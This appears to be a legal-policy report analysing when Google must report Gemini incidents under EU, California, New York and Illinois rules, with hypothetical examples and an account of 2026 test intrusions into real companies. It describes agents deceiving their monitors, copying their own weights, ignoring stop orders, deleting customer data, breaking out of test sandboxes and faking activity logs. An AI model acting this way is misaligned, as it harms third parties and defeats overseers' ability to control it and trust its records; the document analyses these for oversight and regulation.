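A company cannot design a reporting procedure in the three days after an incident. National Law Review recommends an escalation procedure with backup staff, and a simulated incident to test whether people recognise a possible trigger and quickly reach someone who can decide. To meet the deadline reliably, Google would need:

- Staff on call at weekends. They must be able to receive a warning from any Google product that uses Gemini, including business products where the customer may be the first to notice an injury.
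- Written criteria. A support worker does not need to interpret the statute, but should know to escalate a case if someone was hurt, if a model ignored an instruction to stop, or if it interfered with its own monitoring.
- Authority to file. One person, with a deputy, should be able to send a report before engineers have found the cause.
- Access to the portal. The state requires large developers to confirm that the people who use it are authorised to act for the company, which Google should do before it has anything to report.
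- A record of timing. National Law Review advises companies to note when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed them, and when they decided whether to report.

The criteria are the hardest of these to write. Staff will miss incidents if the criteria are too narrow, and lawyers will have to review wrong answers and software faults if they are too broad. Deception cases are especially difficult, because staff would have to judge within three days whether a model's behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An engineer who understands the behaviour may not know the legal test, so engineers and lawyers have to be available together.

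### Illinois will have the same deadline

Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also sets a 72-hour deadline. The clock starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois has no separate trigger for when a developer determines that an incident occurred, but this should make little difference, since a developer that has determined this will normally already have had reason to believe it.

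In Illinois, reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and contain the same four items as in California and New York. The deadline falls to 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists categories of incident that closely resemble those in the other two states.

Sources differ about when Illinois's incident-reporting duty begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists several duties, including incident reporting, under the date 1 January 2028, although the date may apply only to the first item, the published framework. A summary by Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, gives 1 January 2027 for incident reports and 2028 for audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* also says the law takes effect at the start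 of 2027. Google should prepare for the earlier date, which would take little extra work because it will need a 72-hour procedure for New York by then anyway.

### Early warnings and premature reports

The main argument for a short deadline is that authorities can act on an early warning. The legislature relied on this argument in its findings. The office of Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Act's Senate sponsor, said in a June 2025 press release that the bill would keep New York "ahead of emerging threats".

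The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made the most detailed defence of the 72 hours in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025). He argued that companies commonly have the same period to report cybersecurity breaches, and that waiting longer could have serious consequences. Unnamed critics had suggested that reporting would interfere with a company's response to the incident. He replied that the report could be two sentences long, and wrote a sample.

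He is convincing about how long a report takes to write, but his sample concerned unauthorised access to a model, which the original Act covered if it showed an increased risk. The amended Act requires a company to explain why an event meets a narrower legal definition, often by stating that its model injured someone. Two sentences may still be enough, but they will need more careful legal work.

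A company may also report too early and get the facts wrong. Business groups objected that California's 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, and that objection applies more strongly to 72 hours. The Act reduces the problem by requiring only a reasonable belief and allowing amended reports. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. Google should therefore not face a penalty under that rule for an honest mistake in an early report.

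Defensive reports are harder to prevent. A company can face a penalty for failing to report but not for reporting too much, so its lawyers have a reason to report doubtful cases. They also have a reason to write each report with a future lawsuit in mind. The Act preserves a large developer's right to assert that someone or something else was responsible. Berman and Oberfield point out that companies can limit their liability by hedging about what they controlled and what third parties did. Such hedging could make a report less useful, but a company without that right might disclose even less.

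*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* raises a different concern, that the 72-hour rule creates another distinct state standard while the Trump administration is seeking a single federal one. Illinois has since adopted the same deadline, so companies have fewer different deadlines to plan for than this concern might suggest.

The early-warning argument has also weakened since 2025, because the amended Act rarely requires a report until someone has been hurt. In the earlier example of stolen Gemini weights, Google discovered the theft on 5 March and learned on 1 July that the thief had used the model to injure a patient. New York's current law would require a report by 4 July, 12 days before California's deadline. The original Act would probably have required one by 8 March, when the state could have warned hospitals before the attack.

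## Which events involving a Gemini model would have to be reported?

A theft of Gemini's weights that injures nobody is probably reportable in Europe but not in California or New York. An agent's deception of Google's monitors is often reportable in California and New York but not in Europe. The table below applies the three sets of reporting rules, and the disclosure clause in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, to six kinds of event.

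This section assumes that each event happens after New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also assumes that the model exceeds every compute threshold, reached the European market after August 2025 and has some connection to New York.

| Event | EU AI Office | California | New York | Google's disclosure clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy Gemini's weights and nobody gets hurt | Yes under the Code of Practice, within 5 days; doubtful under the AI Act alone | No | No | Only if the model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
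| A user dies after long conversations with Gemini | Yes, within 10 days, if Google reasonably suspects that Gemini contributed | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No |
| Criminals or a state group use Gemini in a cyberattack | Within 5 days if the attack causes a serious breach; no report for a failed attempt | Only if a catastrophic risk materializes; 15 days | Same test; 72 hours | No |
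| An internal Gemini agent deceives its monitors | No, unless the agent also copies model weights or causes a listed harm | Yes, within 15 days, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same test; 72 hours | No |
| A Gemini agent deletes a customer's data | Within 15 days if the loss is serious harm to property or infringes fundamental rights duties | No, unless a catastrophic risk materializes | Same as California | No |
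| A Gemini model disrupts a hospital or power network | Within 2 days if the disruption is serious and irreversible | Within 15 days if a loss of control kills or injures someone | Same test; 72 hours | No |

"No" in the last column means that the event alone does not meet the clause, but it could lead Google to make the finding about the model that the clause requires.

### Stolen weights

The Code of Practice can be read as requiring a report of any theft of model weights, or only of a theft that causes a harm listed in the AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* uses the broader reading, listing weight theft as a serious incident alongside deaths and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Google has signed the Code, so it should follow the broader reading.

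If the model has reached a CCL, theft is the most likely of the six events to fall under Google's own clause, because the thief can remove the safeguards that made the risk acceptable.

A theft of Gemini weights would be reportable in California and New York if it led to an injury, but Google may have trouble finding out whether it did. ynet's *גוגל*, a Hebrew-language article on Google's threat research, describes a Chinese espionage group that ran open models inside its victims' cloud accounts, out of reach of the monitoring on commercial AI services. A thief could run stolen Gemini weights the same way, and Google would then probably learn of an injury only from the victim or the police.

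**Example – A theft that Google discovers on Monday 1 March 2027**

In a hypothetical case, Google's security team finds that an intruder copied a Gemini model's weights in February. The European reporting deadline runs from the discovery, because Google knows at once that its model is involved. Google's first report is due by Saturday 6 March. If Google files it on Friday 5 March, the first update is due by 2 April.

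The theft alone does not start a reporting deadline in New York or California. Google never has to report it to either state if nobody gets hurt.

Suppose someone buys the stolen model and uses it to break into a chemical plant's control system, and a worker suffers burns. Google learns of the injury and its link to the theft at 10 am on Monday 7 June.

| Authority | Deadline for the theft alone | Deadline after the injury |
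|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 6 March | 12 June, if the attack counts as a new incident |
| New York | None | 10 am on 10 June |
| California | None | 22 June |
| A government, under Google's clause | None | None |

California might therefore not learn of the theft until 113 days after Google discovered it. If the same attacker could soon injure people at other plants, Google would also have to warn the police or another suitable authority by 10 am on 8 June.

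Reporting an incident to European authorities would not satisfy the reporting requirement in New York's RAISE Act. IRMI, a publisher of guidance on risk and insurance, explains that duties under the act apply in addition to duties under other laws.

Google can't recover every copy of a stolen file, but it could still treat the incident as resolved and end the European updates once it had adopted measures to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

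### A death after long conversations with Gemini

In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google over his death. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* reports that it was the first suit of its kind against the company. Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel. The complaint alleges that Gemini drew him into a romantic delusion about a sentient "AI wife" and directed him to kill himself that October to join her.

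Google expressed condolences and said it designs Gemini not to suggest self-harm. It also said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

None of the three laws required a report when Gavalas died. California's law was not yet in force, and New York's still isn't. The complaint names Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google has until August 2027 to make that model comply with the EU's rules.

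If a similar death involved a newer model, Google would probably have to report it in Europe. The Code covers indirect involvement and requires only a reasonable suspicion. A lawsuit doesn't establish the link by itself, but Google can compare the complaint with its own records of the conversations. Its statement about the hotline suggests it did so in the Gavalas case. Once those records gave Google reason to suspect Gemini had contributed to the death, it would have 10 days to report it.

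The Act's definition does not specify where the harm must occur, so it is uncertain whether Google would have to report a death in Florida to the AI Office.

In California and New York, a single death is reportable if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. Neither side in the Gavalas case describes a loss of control. The complaint asserts that Gemini's behaviour "was not a malfunction" but the expected result of Google's design. Google says the model repeatedly offered help. On either account, the death would fall outside both states' definitions.

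The complaint also alleges that Gemini encouraged Gavalas to stage a "catastrophic accident" at Miami International Airport. If a user carried out such a plan and killed more than 50 people, a lawyer could argue that a person who gave the same encouragement would be guilty of murder. Conduct of that kind is one possible source of catastrophic risk. The alleged plan led to no accident, so it would be at most a near miss.

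A newer suit concerns a user who survived. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiff's lawyers, describes a 13-year-old girl who used Gemini on a school laptop and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. The suit alleges that Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan suicide and coached her to hide her distress. Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, many of the messages discussed anxiety, depression and methods of suicide.

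In Europe, harm like this could be reportable within 15 days, because the Code covers serious harm to mental health. Even if the girl had injured herself, SB 53 would require a report only if someone had lost control of the model. The suit also includes a claim under a separate California law on companion chatbots, which addresses this kind of harm.

Google's framework also fits both cases poorly. Its CCL for harmful manipulation covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour, with expected harm on a severe scale. But Google DeepMind treats this as a risk of misuse, in which someone uses the model to harm others. Neither complaint alleges that a third person used Gemini against the victim.

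### Cyberattacks that use Gemini

Google publishes evidence of this kind of misuse. The 8 September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers attackers' use of Gemini and of other companies' tools. According to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026), a China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to build a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion with limited human help.

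ynet reports that APT42, an Iranian state group, used models including Gemini. Its members used AI models to gather intelligence, draft phishing messages and develop attack infrastructure. Google said that it had blocked the accounts involved.

These accounts don't describe a specific breach that Gemini caused, so they don't show that Google failed to report one. None of the three laws requires Google to report a failed attempt.

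A successful attack could be reportable in Europe. If a phishing message written by Gemini let APT42 into a ministry's network, and the breach was serious, Google would have five days to report it after learning of Gemini's involvement. The Code sets no minimum for how much the model must have contributed, so on a literal reading, even correcting the message's spelling might count. A requirement that Gemini's help made a real difference would be more sensible.

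Google is unusually well placed to connect its model with an attack because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches. Most developers can see what attackers asked their models for but not what happened to the victims. The September edition draws on both Mandiant's investigations and Google's records of Gemini misuse.

This makes it harder for Google to claim that it was unaware. One Google team might know that a group used Gemini to write a particular tool, while another team finds that tool in a victim's network. Google would then arguably have enough information to suspect a link, even if the teams had not shared their findings.

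Google's public threat reports would come too late to replace an incident report. The September edition described trends from April to June. If the AI Office had relied on that edition to learn of an attack on 30 June, it would have waited 10 weeks.

California and New York would require reports of very few such attacks, partly because their definitions exclude attacks that people supervise. Financial Express notes that human attackers remained involved in the activity described in September.

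That may be changing. The next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 16 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, it describes a tool called exploit_agent, which analyses and exploits vulnerabilities without a human in the loop. Researchers associated the tool with activity against French websites, but the newspaper does not link it to Gemini.

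The size of the harm will remain the greater obstacle to reporting. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The article does not name the chatbot, but if it had been a covered Gemini model, Google would probably have had to report the attack to the AI Office. Google would have had to report it to California only if the attack carried a foreseeable risk of catastrophic loss, and perhaps only if that loss had occurred.

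### An internal agent that deceives its monitors

A Gemini agent writing code inside Google might feed false records to the system that monitors it. Google must report this to both states if it meets their test for a reportable deception.

Google's framework addresses the ability behind this behaviour through its Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. When a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind requires the following process:

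1. Staff periodically assess the remaining risk that the model will act against Google's intentions.
2. They may consider its tendencies, its abilities and Google's defences against it. They must account for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure.
3. If the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

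This process doesn't include telling a government, and the disclosure clause doesn't add that step because it covers only Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). After a deception, Google's staff could follow the framework fully, including a thorough risk assessment, and still miss both states' reporting deadlines.

The risk assessment could nevertheless help Google decide whether to report. Under the framework, Google may accept the risk from a model at this TCL if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies needed to cause significant harm. A real deception is strong evidence against that judgement. Staff would have to reassess the model, and their findings could show whether the deception had revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

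Google's lawyers could also cite the TCL as a reason not to report, but the argument would be weak. They might say that a model at this level poses no catastrophic risk because TCLs concern significant but not severe harm. However, both states list evading the developer's control as a route to catastrophic risk, and this TCL describes a model that might undermine human control.

Cal OES might still see the assessment's findings in one of the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires, but perhaps long after the deadline for an incident report.

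In Europe, deception is mainly a risk that providers must assess. The glossary in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines it broadly enough to include a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. The Code sets no reporting deadline for such behaviour on its own.

If the agent deceives its monitors in order to copy its own weights, then on the broader reading Google would have five days to tell the AI Office, because the Code's definition of weight theft includes theft by the model itself. Google would probably have to report this to both states too, since a model that has secretly copied itself is good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

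### An agent that deletes a customer's data

If a coding agent destroyed years of work without injuring anyone, California and New York would not require a report unless a catastrophic risk had materialized. This would be true even if the agent had ignored repeated orders to stop.

In Europe, the main question is whether the deletion caused serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems offers some help by analogy. The factors Taylor Wessing draws from it include how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* suggests that companies subject to both reporting regimes may use the draft as a reference point.

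**Example – Two customers lose their files**

Suppose a photography studio asks a Gemini agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes the studio's archive. If the studio restores everything from a backup the next morning, Google almost certainly would not have to report the incident.

An engineering firm makes the same request and loses the only copy of ten years of designs. The damage is permanent and the files were central to the business, so Google should report the incident to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that Gemini was involved.

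If the files contained personal data, the loss might also infringe data protection duties. The loss of a clinic's only copy of its patients' records would be a clear candidate for a report, even if the records had little commercial value. Google would often depend on the customer to tell it what the files contained.

### A disrupted hospital or power network

Google might have to report the same disruption to one authority or to all three, depending on its cause.

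**Example – One hospital failure with three possible causes**

A hospital's computers fail for a week, and a patient dies because surgeons have to postpone an operation.

- A Gemini agent that manages the network ignores an order to stop and shuts the computers down. Google must report this to Europe, California and New York, because a loss of control caused a death.
- A criminal gang directs a Gemini agent through an attack step by step. Google must tell the AI Office but not the two states, because the gang remained in control of the agent.
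- A technician follows bad advice from Gemini and wipes a server. Again, Google must tell only the AI Office. Gemini contributed indirectly, but nobody lost control of it.

In all three versions, Google would have at most 10 days to report the death to the AI Office. It would have five days to report the gang's attack if the breach was serious, and two days if the disruption was irreversible.

Google's researchers have described a major campaign against American medical facilities by UNC6508, a China-linked group. ITPro reports that the group used compromised cloud accounts to host a local model, and ynet reports that it was stealing intellectual property and AI research. Neither article describes a hospital shutdown or mentions Gemini in connection with the campaign.

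If a malfunctioning Gemini agent cut off a city's electricity for an evening without hurting anyone or seriously damaging property, Google might not have to tell any of the three authorities, because the disruption would probably not be irreversible.

### Where the duties overlap and where they leave gaps

All three laws require a report when a loss of control kills or seriously injures someone. A minor injury could be enough in California and New York but not in Europe. On the broader reading of the Code, all three also require a report when an agent deceives Google in order to copy its own weights and so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

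Most of the other harmful events are reportable only in Europe. They include the theft of model weights that injures nobody, a death after conversations with a chatbot, a serious but not catastrophic cyberattack, and the permanent loss of valuable data. The European definition focuses on the harm, while the American definitions also require a particular cause or a very large scale. The main exception is deception, which can be reportable in the two states even when it has harmed nobody.

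None of the laws requires an incident report for these events:

- a cyberattack that Google blocks before it causes any harm
- a deletion that the customer can quickly reverse
- a deception that shows no material increase in catastrophic risk and causes no other harm
- a test result showing that a model has reached a TCL or CCL.

Google's disclosure clause could apply to the last of these if the model had reached a CCL and the risk was unmitigated. It would not fill the other gaps.

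The most discussed gap in American law concerns AI agents that break into another company's computers without injuring anyone. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents and that Senator Wiener considered this a mistake.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The word "could" would extend the monitoring to near misses.

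But the quoted proposal is for monitoring and does not mention reports to the state. It also covers only training and evaluation, so it would not apply if a criminal used a released Gemini model to break into the same company.

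## Did Gemini's intrusions into three companies in May 2026 have to be reported?

On the public facts, Google did not have to report the intrusions to California, or to New York, where the RAISE Act was not yet in force. It is less certain whether Google had to report them in Europe, because that depends on which Gemini model was involved and how serious the breaches were. Google has not named the model or the three companies, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*.

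### What happened in the test

Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of advanced AI models, ran the exercise in May 2026. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) describes it as a "capture the flag" test, in which a model has to retrieve information from a target's software. The target was a fictional company in a test environment, but it had the same name as a real one.

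Irregular says that Gemini was given internet access by accident. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system at the real company. In the other two cases, it searched the web, found login details in public repositories, and used them to enter the other companies' systems.

Google says that Gemini stopped each time once it detected that it had reached a real company, though Google had an obvious interest in saying so. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model retrieved no information.

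It is less clear whose mistake the internet connection was. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically ran with internet access. OpenAI similarly blamed its own incidents at Irregular on a misunderstanding that left the test systems online while the models had been told they were in a simulation, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

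Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July. It did so after learning that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. Google confirmed the events on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. By then, Google had known about them for at least seven weeks.

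### Why Google did not announce it

Google felt that the intrusions did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google told the Guardian that the model had not damaged the companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives a second reason, that Google's safety checks had worked as intended. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said "the model acted appropriately".

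TechSpot wrote that Google had kept the matter quiet for months and had not been very forthcoming. Constantin noted that Google was the last of four companies to disclose what Irregular calls a single issue. She accepted that a model behaving aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing the task it was given, but said this does not make the outcomes harmless. Kerns was more sympathetic and blamed human error at Irregular.

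Google's best argument is that Gemini stopped. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Claude continued after identifying the companies it had entered as real. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and a company has to investigate an intrusion even if nothing was taken. The test environment also failed to keep the model off the internet, so it is a stretch to say that the safety checks worked.

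None of the three reporting regimes would have required Google to tell the public, because incident reports go to an authority. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose breaches. Google's reasons for not announcing the intrusions therefore don't settle whether it should have told a regulator.

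Google may have reported the intrusions. A Google spokesperson said that the company "notified authorities", according to *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times. The story does not say which authorities Google notified or when. They could be the police, a cybersecurity agency, Cal OES or the AI Office, and Google could have notified them in July or on the day of the announcement. Other accounts mention only that Google made sure the three companies knew. The spokesperson's remark is therefore weak evidence that Google filed an incident report under any of these laws.

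### Why California's definition does not fit

SB 53 was in force in May, but none of its four kinds of critical safety incident matches what Google and Irregular describe.

Two of the incident types, the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody has reported an injury, or any access to Gemini's weights. Without an injury, it doesn't matter whether Google "lost control" of a model that stopped by itself.

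The intrusions do not fit the category of harm from a materialized catastrophic risk either. Gemini acted without close human supervision, but three logins with guessed or exposed passwords do not suggest danger on the scale the statute requires, unless one of the companies ran something like a chemical plant.

The last possibility is deception of the developer, which no published account describes. The model used a connection that was already open and, according to Google, treated the websites as part of its task. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, KQED reports that OpenAI's models found and exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service to reach the internet.

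Google could not have avoided this category simply because the events took place during a test. SB 53's exclusion for tests applies only to deception, and only if the test was designed to provoke it. Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking ability, so if Gemini had also falsified its logs, that could have been reportable. Two news outlets describe the exclusion too broadly. KQED writes that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

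California officials have interpreted the law narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 OpenAI agents, "did not meet the threshold" for a report. If that attack was not reportable, three brief intrusions by Gemini are very unlikely to be. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

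Snow's answer may not be final for OpenAI, however. He gave it before METR reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Falsified logs could support a finding of deception. Nobody has reported anything similar about Gemini, so the Gemini case remains the easier of the two.

This result is hard to reconcile with the law's aims. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the reporting system as a way to ensure that officials track "severe or high-risk events". An AI model breaking into companies unprompted is arguably a high-risk event, even when it does little damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that have become documented concerns since SB 53 passed. It concludes that California will need to ensure that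 the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI's proposal for monitoring during evaluations might have helped Google detect the intrusions sooner, but it would not have made them reportable.

### When Google discovered the intrusions

If the intrusions had been reportable in California, Google's 15-day deadline would have depended on when it discovered them. They happened in May at a company Google had engaged, and Google heard about them roughly two months later.

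SB 53 places the duty to report on the developer, and Irregular isn't the developer, so the natural reading is that Google discovered the intrusions in late July. On that reading, a warning on 31 July would have given Google until 15 August to report them.

There are two ways to argue for an earlier date. One is to treat Irregular's knowledge as Google's. Courts sometimes attribute what an agent knows to the business it acts for, and Adkins called Irregular "our training partner". But Irregular also tests models for Google's competitors, which makes it look more like an independent contractor. It is also unclear when Irregular found out. If it reviewed old tests only after the Hugging Face attack, it may not have known in May.

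The other argument relies on Google's own records. If Gemini ran on Google's servers during the test, Google may have held a log of every command since May. It could have held that log without discovering what was in it, because a company that runs billions of conversations could not read them all. Still, a developer that never checked the logs of a hacking test would have a weak excuse for not knowing what happened.

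**Example – An injury during an outside test**

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a Gemini agent on 4 May 2027. The agent is meant to attack a fictional factory but enters a real one and starts a machine that injures a worker. At noon on 10 May, the evaluator works out what happened. It tells Google at noon on 28 July.

| Whose knowledge counts | New York's deadline | California's deadline |
|---|---|---|
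| Google's | Noon on 31 July | 12 August |
| The evaluator's | Noon on 13 May | 25 May |

The first row gives the more likely reading in both states. Under that reading, an evaluator's 11-week delay does not count against the developer, even though it also keeps the authorities waiting for 11 weeks.

The same delay could arise in Europe, although the Code's duty to look for incidents would give the AI Office grounds to ask why a provider learned of an incident so late. None of the three regimes requires the evaluator itself to report incidents. Google could fix much of this by contractually requiring evaluators to report any contact with a real system within a day.

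### Was it a serious incident in Europe?

The AI Act alone probably did not require Google to report the intrusions, because it covers only incidents that lead to one of the harms it lists, and Google reports no damage.

The main uncertainty is whether personal data was involved. If one of the accounts gave access to customers' records, the breach could involve data protection duties even though Gemini copied nothing. But login details for two of the companies were already publicly exposed, so any failure to protect the data may have preceded Gemini's intrusions, and it would be difficult to show that the model caused it.

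The Code of Practice is stricter because, on the broader reading, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if no other harm follows. The Code gives cyberattacks as an example of such a breach. Taken literally, that includes any cyberattack, and guessing passwords until a protected system opens can fairly be called one.

The literal reading is too broad, because it makes the word "serious" redundant. Sabin describes the techniques as basic, and the model apparently took nothing. But Gemini entered three companies' systems without authorisation, and neither Google nor Irregular seems to have noticed at the time. A cautious provider would have reported the intrusions, but not reporting them would have been defensible.

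The missing name of the model matters more here than in California.

| Status of the Gemini model | Effect on Google's duty, if the breach was serious |
|---|---|
| On the European market before August 2025 | Google has until August 2027 to make the model comply |
| Released in Europe since then | Google had to report, and could not rely on the exclusion for testing |
| Unreleased | The Act's application is disputed, but Google's commitment under the Code covers development |

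The third row may apply. Sabin refers to breaches during "routine pre-deployment testing", although she is describing the AI companies' tests in general. If Google released the model between May and late July, it was already on the market when Google learned of the intrusions, and the argument for the research and testing exclusion would be much weaker.

Google could add that Irregular never planned to test Gemini in real-world conditions. But the three companies had no part in the research, and it makes little sense for them to lose the Act's protection because somebody else's test went wrong.

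Later events have not settled whether the intrusions had to be reported. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Gemini's intrusions did far less damage than the Hugging Face attack, so they are closer to the future incidents that *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) says may not be reportable.

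If the Code did apply and Google learned of the intrusions on 31 July, its first report was due by 5 August. One report could have covered all three companies. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular's statement that the Gemini case was not "a materially separate incident" from the others. That would not have excused Google from reporting, because each provider must report incidents involving its own model, even if they share a cause with a competitor's.

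### What New York's two definitions would have made of it

If intrusions like these happened after the amended RAISE Act takes effect, the result would be the same as under California's law, because both laws cover the same four kinds of incident.

The version that legislators passed in June 2025 might well have required a report. Two of its categories fit the facts:

- A critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An open internet connection in a supposedly closed hacking test is a good example, whether the cause was a technical slip or a misunderstanding between Google and Irregular.
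- Autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Irregular asked Gemini to attack a fictional company, not the three real ones. Google could reply that the model was doing its assigned task and had only mistaken the target.

The event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Google could reasonably have argued that it did not, because the techniques were simple and a model's stopping when it recognises a real company is some evidence of lower risk.

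The opposing argument is that the test revealed something new about how the model behaves. Gemini attacked real companies because it misidentified them as part of an exercise, and a more capable model making the same mistake could do much more damage before detecting the error. This argument is slightly stronger, because the condition concerned evidence of risk and did not require harm. Under the original Act, Google would have been wise to report within 72 hours of learning of the intrusions, which means by 3 August if it learned of them on 31 July.

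### How the other developers disclosed theirs

| Developer | What its models did | How the public learned | Authorities named in published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face during an internal test | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models days later | AI Office; law enforcement |
| Anthropic | Entered three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | European Commission |
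| Meta | Entered a third-party service during a test by Irregular | Meta announced it soon after Anthropic | None |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular | The Wall Street Journal reported it, and Google confirmed it on 18 September | Google says it told "authorities" |

Antena 3 contrasts Google with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it says chose to disclose their attacks. That is fair to Anthropic but gives OpenAI too much credit. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the break-in when OpenAI came forward. According to ABC Color, four outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used the German wiki, and counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents there.

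The companies also described their incidents in ways that suited them. Google stressed that Gemini had stopped, and Meta stressed that its model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced cyberattack. Anthropic had less favourable facts to report. According to TechSpot, one of Anthropic's models tried to trick a real developer into accepting malicious code, in addition to the three intrusions.

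According to The Indian Express, an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally" and that it might follow up "more formally". That sounds like a briefing, which is not necessarily the serious incident report that the Act requires. OpenAI later filed an incident report.

No published account describes any of the four companies reporting an incident to Cal OES. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, so they may have had no reason to report. A company could also have reported voluntarily without the public knowing, because the reports are exempt from public records requests.

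Google's silence stands out mainly because of its timing. In July, KQED warned that the lack of similar disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean that they had had no incidents. By the end of that month, Google knew that its own model had been involved. It said nothing publicly while its competitors' incidents prompted hearings and calls for new laws, and legislators discussed the problem without knowing that Gemini was part of it.

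### What could still change the answer

Several facts that Google or Irregular could supply would affect the analysis:

- What the accounts controlled. Access to a marketing site is trivial. Administrator access to a hospital's records would make the breach serious in Europe even if the model left at once.
- Where the companies are. The AI Office would have a much stronger interest if one of the three was European.
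- What Gemini's reasoning shows. If the model suspected that a company was real and carried on anyway, Google's main defence would weaken. If it also hid this from its monitors, the event could move towards California's deception category.
- When Google first had the facts. "Late July" could cover ten days or so, and Google's own logs might go back to May.
- Which authorities Google notified. A report to the AI Office in early August would largely answer the European question, whereas a call to the police would leave it open.

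## Who would know if Google failed to report an incident?

Google would usually know first, and it decides whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. In California, it also has some influence over when the reporting deadline starts, because SB 53 counts from when a company discovers an incident but does not define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define the word themselves. If Google wrongly decided not to report an incident, the authorities would receive no report from it, just as they would if no incident had occurred.

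Ziosi describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies manage and disclose their own risks and government bodies check their claims. An authority can check a report it has received, but it needs a tip or a reason to ask before it can learn that a company failed to file one.

### Employees who speak up

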